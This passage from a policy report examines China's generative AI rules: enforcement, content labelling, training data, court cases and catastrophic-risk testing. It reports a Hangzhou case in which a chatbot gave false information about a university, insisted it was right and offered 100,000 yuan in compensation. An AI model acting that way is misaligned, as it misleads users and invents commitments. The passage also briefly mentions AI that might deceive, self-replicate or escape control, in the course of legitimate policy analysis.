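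Large companies have also avoided heavy published penalties. In May 2025 a national cybersecurity centre named 35 apps, including the chatbots Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, for collecting personal data unlawfully, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). A month later Shanghai officials summoned the operator of Dreamland AI, a companion chatbot, over vulgar content and told it to improve its moderation, according to MLex's *China AI chatbot operator summoned by Shanghai regulator over content moderation failures* (2025). When the CAC acted against three ByteDance services in April 2026, it mentioned warnings and penalties for those responsible but gave no details, Reuters noted.

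Criminal law is the clearest exception to lenient enforcement. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai sentenced two developers of Alien Chat, another companion app, for producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other eighteen months. They appealed. No large AI company has had comparable treatment.

Zhang's argument also leaves out much of the burden companies face before launch. A company that has spent months satisfying the CAC's testers has already met the strictest part of the regime, so officials have less reason to fine it. The regime is lenient in its fines and toward harms such as careless handling of data, but not toward political content or entering the market without permission. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau found a similar imbalance inside the companies it inspected. Most put their protective resources into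 reducing wrong outputs from their models and had no verifiable control over how data moved or what it was used for.

### Labels on generated content

The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, set out detailed instructions for a labelling duty that the deep synthesis rules had stated only in general terms. The CAC issued the Measures jointly with the ministries of industry and public security and the broadcasting administration. A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, sets the technical requirements.

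Services whose output could mislead people must add a visible or audible label. In text, the label is a notice at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. On an image, the lettering must be at least 5 percent as high as the image's shortest side. A video must show the label from its opening frame for at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a short rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

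The provider must also write a hidden label into the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content. This label records that the content is AI-generated, the provider's name or code, and a reference number for the item. The Sichuan mini-program had neither kind of label and also failed to put visible labels on content that users exported.

Platforms that distribute content have to check the metadata of what users upload, and their duty varies with what they find:

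| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identify the content as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares it | The content may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove, alter or forge a label. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content and check their labelling materials. The rules leave one large gap, because a provider may give a user a copy without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. The copy should still contain the metadata, but a screenshot removes it, and the platform then depends on the user's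 honesty or its own detection software.

Enforcement in 2026 has mainly targeted people who post unlabelled AI-generated content. In February the authorities announced that they had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). By early May they had removed more than 98,000 accounts, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026). The ByteDance case is more telling because it targeted a company that makes the tools, in this case the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the CAC cited the Interim Measures, the Cybersecurity Law and the labelling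 rules.

### Training data and personal information

Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, to respect intellectual property, and to have consent or another legal basis for any personal information they train on. The sampling tests for filing check some of these requirements, but they cannot determine what counts as lawful.

Chinese copyright law is unclear on AI training. The Copyright Law lists the uses of a work that need no permission, and training a commercial AI model is not among them. Developers can argue that a model learns from works without reproducing them for anyone, but no statute supports this argument. The rules on personal information are somewhat clearer. A company may process information that people have already made public, within a reasonable scope, unless they object or the processing would seriously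 affect their interests. A developer can therefore defend collecting a scientist's published biography more easily than collecting a leaked medical file. LexisNexis lists the possible penalties for unlawfully training on personal information, from fines and confiscated income to loss of a business licence and criminal prosecution.

Article 11 protects what users type by barring providers from collecting personal information they do not need and from unlawfully keeping or sharing records that identify a user. TC260-003, the standard used for the filing tests, also requires companies to let users stop them from training on their conversations, and suggests that the setting be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

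Regulators have rarely taken public action against training datasets. The first phase of the 2026 campaign removed nine open-source datasets, compared with more than 14,000 products. Copyright disputes have gone to the courts instead.

### The two Ultraman cases

Ultraman is a Japanese television superhero owned by Tsuburaya Productions. Its Chinese licensee, Shanghai Character License Administrative Company, sued two AI companies and won both cases, on different grounds.

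The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first case on 8 February 2024. The defendant ran a website, called Tab in the judgment, that sold AI drawing to members. The defendant had no image model of its own and bought the service from another company through an API. When the licensee asked the site for Ultraman, it produced close copies, and when asked for variations, it produced Ultraman with new features such as long hair. The court held that the copies infringed the right of reproduction and the variations infringed the right of adaptation.

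The court used the Interim Measures, which were written for regulators, as a standard of care to decide whether the company was at fault in a private lawsuit. The company counted as a provider even though the model belonged to somebody else. The court concluded that the company had not taken reasonable care because it lacked the complaint channel that Article 15 requires, had not warned users against infringing other people's rights, and had not labelled its images.

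The licensee asked for 300,000 yuan and received 10,000. The defendant had begun blocking the word "Ultraman" after the lawsuit started, although the names of individual Ultraman characters still worked as prompts, and the court saw little sign of wider harm. The court ordered the defendant to filter prompts more thoroughly but refused to order the removal of Ultraman from the training data, because the defendant had not trained the model.

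In the Hangzhou case, the defendant's platform let users upload pictures to train their own LoRAs, small add-ons that teach an existing image model a particular character or style. Some users made and shared Ultraman LoRAs, which anyone on the platform could use to generate more Ultraman pictures. The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024, and the city's intermediate court upheld the decision on 30 December.

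The Hangzhou courts found the platform liable for helping users infringe copyright, but not for infringing it directly, since users had supplied the pictures and published the LoRAs. A platform does not have to inspect every upload in advance, but this one should have noticed the infringement because Ultraman is famous, the LoRAs appeared under recommended categories with recognisable cover images, and they reliably produced the character. The platform also earned money from the service and could have prevented the infringement at reasonable cost. The courts awarded 30,000 yuan, including the licensee's expenses.

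| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplied Ultraman | The bought-in model | Users, through uploaded pictures and LoRAs |
| Liability | Direct infringement | Contributory infringement |
| Basis for fault | Duties in the Interim Measures | What the platform should have known and could have prevented |
| Damages | 10,000 yuan | 30,000 yuan |

The courts reasoned differently mostly because the facts differed. In the Guangzhou case, a user typed a name and the company's service returned the infringing picture, so there was no other uploader to hold responsible. In the Hangzhou case there was another uploader, and the courts could apply the established rules for platforms that host other people's material. The Interim Measures were less useful there, because their requirement for a complaints channel does not help a judge decide whether a platform should have recognised Ultraman on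 its own pages.

The Hangzhou courts also favoured a relatively tolerant approach to using works as training data and a stricter one to what a model produces and how people use it. On that view, a developer might lawfully train on Ultraman pictures so long as the purpose was not to reproduce them. This is encouraging for developers but far from settled, because neither case concerned a company that had trained a large model on copyrighted work, and Chinese judgments do not bind other courts.

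### A chatbot's false answer

A later decision of the Hangzhou Internet Court concerned harm from inaccurate answers. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about a university and received false information about its campus. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan.

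The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The court found that a chatbot is not a legal person, so it could not make a promise in its own name, and that nothing suggested the company had meant to be bound by its output. It also treated the chatbot as a service, not a product. Chinese product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of fault, but a person harmed by a service has to show that the provider was careless.

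The company had displayed clear warnings that answers could be wrong and had used retrieval (looking up documents before answering) to reduce errors. The court considered that enough for an ordinary question, but it would apply a stricter standard to content that the law prohibits. Its reasoning follows the final text of the Measures, which has a softer accuracy rule than the April 2023 draft. The user's case would have been much stronger under the draft.

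The government proposes to apply that approach more widely. On 26 November 2026 the National Data Administration, the agency responsible for data policy, published draft opinions on data rules for AI. Companies would have to take reasonable and necessary measures to keep their systems from producing prohibited content, infringing privacy, trade secrets or copyright, or contradicting "mainstream values". They would also need emergency procedures and a channel for complaints. Companies would be liable for the harm they caused unless they had followed the law and taken such measures, which they could use as a factual basis for reducing or escaping liability.

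Opinions of this kind guide policy but do not bind judges, and even the draft's wording would give a company only an argument, not immunity. The chatbot's operator in Hangzhou could have made that argument by pointing to its warnings and retrieval system, but the drawing site in Guangzhou could not have, because it had no complaints channel, user warnings or labels.

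## Foreign services, catastrophic risk and a general AI law, 2023 to 2026

The Interim Measures also apply to companies based abroad that serve the mainland public. Chinese officials cannot easily summon these companies, so Article 20 provides for action against the service itself. If the service breaks Chinese law or the Measures, the CAC notifies the relevant agencies, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures" against it. The obvious technical measure is to block access. Article 23 requires foreign investors in generative AI to follow the ordinary rules on foreign investment. Neither article bars a foreign company from filing a model.

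App stores began to enforce the new rules before the Measures took effect. At the start of August 2023, Apple removed a batch of ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store. The developer of OpenCat, one of the removed apps, published a notice in which Apple wrote that ChatGPT lacked the permits to operate in China and mentioned a licence from the industry ministry. Many of the apps were small products that passed questions to OpenAI's model, so their developers had no model of their own to file.

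OpenAI does not offer its services in China either. In June 2024 it told developers that from 9 July it would block API traffic from countries it did not support, including China. In response, several Chinese companies offered to help those developers switch to domestic models. Apple's application is therefore better evidence of how the CAC would treat a foreign applicant than the absence of American chatbots is.

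### Apple Intelligence

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, its AI features for writing, image editing and Siri, in June 2024. The American version can pass requests to ChatGPT, so Apple needed a local partner for China. It first chose Baidu, but Baidu's models fell short of its standards, according to a report in The Information cited in Business Recorder's *Apple teams up with Alibaba to bring AI features for iPhones*. Firstpost reported that Baidu also wanted more access to user data than Apple would allow. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple had picked his company. *Apple’s AI partnership with Alibaba excites Chinese iOS developers ahead of conference* (Cao, 2025) noted that any model inside Apple Intelligence would still need regulatory approval.

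Approval took another seventeen months. 陈's *国行苹果AI"靴子落地"，但阿里、苹果的硬仗才刚开始* (2026) reports that Apple's Shanghai subsidiary completed its filing on 8 July 2026, with iPhones as the stated use. A week later the CAC announced the filing along with those of six other services that run on phones, in a notice republished by 网信北京 as *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026). The other six included services for Samsung and Huawei, according to a newspaper report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026). Apple has not disclosed when it applied, so it is unknown how much of the seventeen months the CAC spent on testing.

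In August, Reuters' *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba’s support* (2026) cited three people who said Apple had trained a language model specifically for China. Reuters wrote that this would make Apple the first foreign company with approval to offer its own model there. Samsung's service was in the same batch, so this is true only if Samsung uses another company's model. Reuters could not establish which tasks would go to Apple's model and which to Qwen, Alibaba's family of models.

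The phones needed clearance separate from the filing. In October the industry ministry added Apple Intelligence, Qwen and Alibaba's Tongyi Wanxiang to the network access permits for the iPhone Duo, the iPhone 18 Pro and several older models, according to InternetUA's *Китай схвалив використання ШІ від Alibaba в iPhone* (2026). This cleared Alibaba's models for use in those phones, although Tate (2026), in *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*, and others reported it as clearance for the models themselves. Qwen's own app already had 167 million active users in June.

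The Chinese government must also approve later updates to the AI models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). If so, Apple faces a stricter requirement than the text of Article 17, which requires providers to update their filings but does not mention approval.

Apple and Alibaba announced the launch plan on 31 October. Developers could test the service from 4 November, as TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) reported, and a general release would follow in December with the iOS 27.3 update. Siri can pass a question, photo or document to Qwen with the user's permission, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026). The release also includes translation, summaries and photo editing, but not the newer, more capable Siri. Xinhua's *Alibaba's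 Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership* (2026) reported that the release is open to people who bought a compatible iPhone in China, and to those whose device location and Apple account are both set to China.

The service had still not launched by 4 December. Apple had released a third test version of iOS 27.3 on 30 November, and 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026) predicted that the final version would arrive within the month. Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) suggested a mid-December release.

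Apple's experience suggests that a foreign company can complete the filing if it sets up a Chinese entity to file and accepts the same content rules as everyone else. But Apple is an unusual applicant because it makes phones in China, sells many of them there and partnered with Alibaba. A foreign company offering only a chatbot would have much less to bargain with.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

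The filing tests concentrate on the content a model generates. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk are mainly concerned with its capabilities, such as whether it could break into a power grid, escape its operators' control or help somebody make a biological weapon.

TC260-003, the standard behind the tests, tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious with AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI being used to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it attaches no test, question bank or pass rate to these dangers, and none of its 31 scored risks is a dangerous capability.

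Some dangerous answers would still count against a model. A recipe for a bomb could fail as terrorist or violent content, and a careful company would include requests for one in its bank of questions the model should refuse. This tests whether a model declines a plain request, but not whether it has the knowledge or whether a determined user could extract it by rephrasing the question or retraining the model.

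TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and revised a year later, goes much further. The first version warns that AI could make it easier for non-experts to obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could automate cyberattacks. It also says future systems might acquire resources, replicate themselves and try to seize control from humans. It advises developers to keep sensitive material on weapons out of their training data. The 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of its principles. But the framework is guidance, and a company can complete its filing without showing that it has followed any of this advice.

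The CAC does not publish the questions its own officials ask, so it may test for some of these capabilities privately. Chinese researchers know how to run such tests. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a risk framework with warning levels for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and foreign models and concluded that none had crossed its most serious threshold. That work had no formal connection to filing.

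### Internal use, open weights and agents

Companies have to file only when they offer a service to the public. A developer that trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research falls under the exemption in Article 2. The exemption makes sense for a chatbot that might say something subversive, because nobody outside the company will read its answers, but it makes less sense for a model that can find security flaws or speed up the development of its successor, because such a model can cause harm before its release.

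Open-weight models create a different gap, because anyone can download their numerical parameters and run them on their own computers. Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, release many of their models this way. The Measures regulate services, so a company that hosts such a model for the mainland public has to file, but the text does not clearly cover someone who only publishes the weights. The download does not include the moderation layer that runs on the company's servers. Users can also train away the model's refusals, and users abroad are outside the regime. A chatbot's filing is therefore weak evidence of how safe the downloadable model is.

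The tests are also poorly suited to agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails, running code or making purchases. The Measures define generative AI by its ability to produce content, and the standard scores a model's answers one at a time. An agent could delete a company's files without producing any text that a reviewer would reject. A test for agents would need to give the system tools and a task, and record what it did.

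### Could filing carry such tests?

There is a good case that the filing regime could be used to test models for dangerous capabilities. China already has what most governments would have to build from nothing: a legal trigger, provincial offices, a standards committee that can add a test without new legislation, and a practice of withholding acceptance until a model passes. Companies also already hand over test accounts with the moderation layer switched off, which is close to what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities would want.

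But the pass rate in the present tests would not work for weapons. If TC260 added biological weapons as a thirty-second risk and kept the 90 percent threshold, a model that gave one workable recipe in 1,000 answers would pass with 99.9 percent. A pass rate suits embarrassing or illegal content, where each bad answer does limited harm, but a single weapon recipe may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Evaluators would need specialists to try hard to extract recipes and judge whether they work. The CAC would have to bring these specialists in from outside, since it relies on outside experts even to draft its rules.

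The other objection is that the CAC regulates internet content, and its tests lean towards political content. It could add tests for catastrophic risk to the filing process, but its staff would then have to divide a company's time between questions about Xi Jinping and questions about pathogens. As far as anyone has reported, companies have lost approval only over the political questions. The CAC has given no public sign that it is about to add tests for catastrophic risk, and they would cover only the models that companies choose to offer to the mainland public.

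### Comparison with the EU and the United States

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) both treat the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough indicator of its danger.

| | China's model filing | EU duties for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public service that could influence opinion | Placing a general-purpose model on the EU market; extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties need yearly revenue over $500 million |
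| Timing | Acceptance before launch | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold; no approval | Publication by the time of release; no approval |
| What is tested | Banned content, discrimination, rights, refusals | Systemic risks, which the EU's code of practice lists as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation | Catastrophic risks, by the developer's own methods |
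| What is published | Name, company, region and number | A summary of training data; a list of systemic-risk models | The developer's safety framework and a report on each new model |

The EU duties have applied since August 2025 and the Californian ones since January 2026. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027. California's SB 53 also partly fills the gap on internal use by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in models they use themselves.

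Federal testing in the United States began with voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a government institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major models before release. The agreements did not let the institute stop a release or require it to publish its results. The institute focuses on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which put California's approach at some legal risk.

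China has the strictest timing of the three, because its officials test the model themselves before release and can keep it off the market. The EU and California rely largely on what developers find and report. But the European and Californian rules cover dangers that could kill large numbers of people, and California requires developers to explain publicly how they handle them. Chinese users can learn that a chatbot passed its tests, but not what the tests were.

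### A general AI law

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law for submission to the national legislature. The 2025 plan dropped the draft and referred only to advancing legislation for the healthy development of AI. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) lists laws on road traffic, teachers and childcare among the year's priorities and does not mention AI.

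Scholars have written their own drafts of a general AI law. A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model law in August 2023 and has revised it since. It proposes a "negative list" of higher-risk activities that would need a permit, with record filing for the rest. Model filing would then split into an openly acknowledged licence for some systems and a genuine record for others. Permit applicants would probably gain the deadlines and written reasons that Chinese licensing law guarantees.

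Another group of scholars, including Zhang Linghan, released a draft in March 2024 that places extra duties on "critical AI", which includes sufficiently large foundation models. If legislators adopted this approach, regulation would depend on a model's scale and importance as well as its influence on public opinion. That would bring China's rules closer to the EU's, and regulators could naturally include tests for dangerous capabilities among the extra duties.

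In October 2026 four institutes, three of them part of Zhejiang University, issued another draft. Scholars interviewed in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (易 and 单, 2026) said it responds to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on smaller businesses. Model filing, algorithm filing and the security assessment are obvious candidates for merging under such a law. None of the three drafts has official status.

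The most concrete text from the government itself is a revision of the Internet Information Services Measures, the State Council regulation of 2000 that governs websites and online services. On 3 July 2026, the CAC opened a second round of comments on the revision. Its 94 articles include a new section on "intelligent information services", which covers labels, recommendation algorithms and the response to "larger" AI safety risks, according to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026). Yicai's summary does not mention model filing.

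The revision could nonetheless require a chatbot company to obtain formal approval before launch, in addition to filing with the CAC. Article 8 of the draft, published by 新华网, would require every internet information service to obtain approval from the telecoms regulator. Article 14 would bar hosting companies from serving customers without an approval number. Model filing lacks the legal basis to be a licence, but the revision, as a State Council regulation, could provide one if its drafters chose to include it.

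Article 29 also allows the authorities to take "necessary measures" against organisations abroad that spread prohibited information and harm China's security or public interest. Article 30 forbids anyone to knowingly help others obtain information that the state has lawfully blocked, which could give officials another ground for acting against ChatGPT resellers. Article 24 bans information that teaches people how to commit crimes or make prohibited items. The ban would plainly cover a chatbot's instructions for building a weapon, but it treats them as content to remove and does not require checking beforehand whether the model can produce them.

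A comprehensive AI law is back on the agenda. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, said that the government would speed up research on AI legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, the planning agency, went further and promised faster work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system (覃, 2026, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*). Wang gave no date and did not say what would happen to filing. A law could give filing a stronger legal basis, introduce fines for failing to file, or replace filing with permits for fewer systems. Wang also said that the government would systematically sum up its experience of governing AI. Model filing is the largest part of that experience, so legislators are more likely to adapt it than to abolish it.
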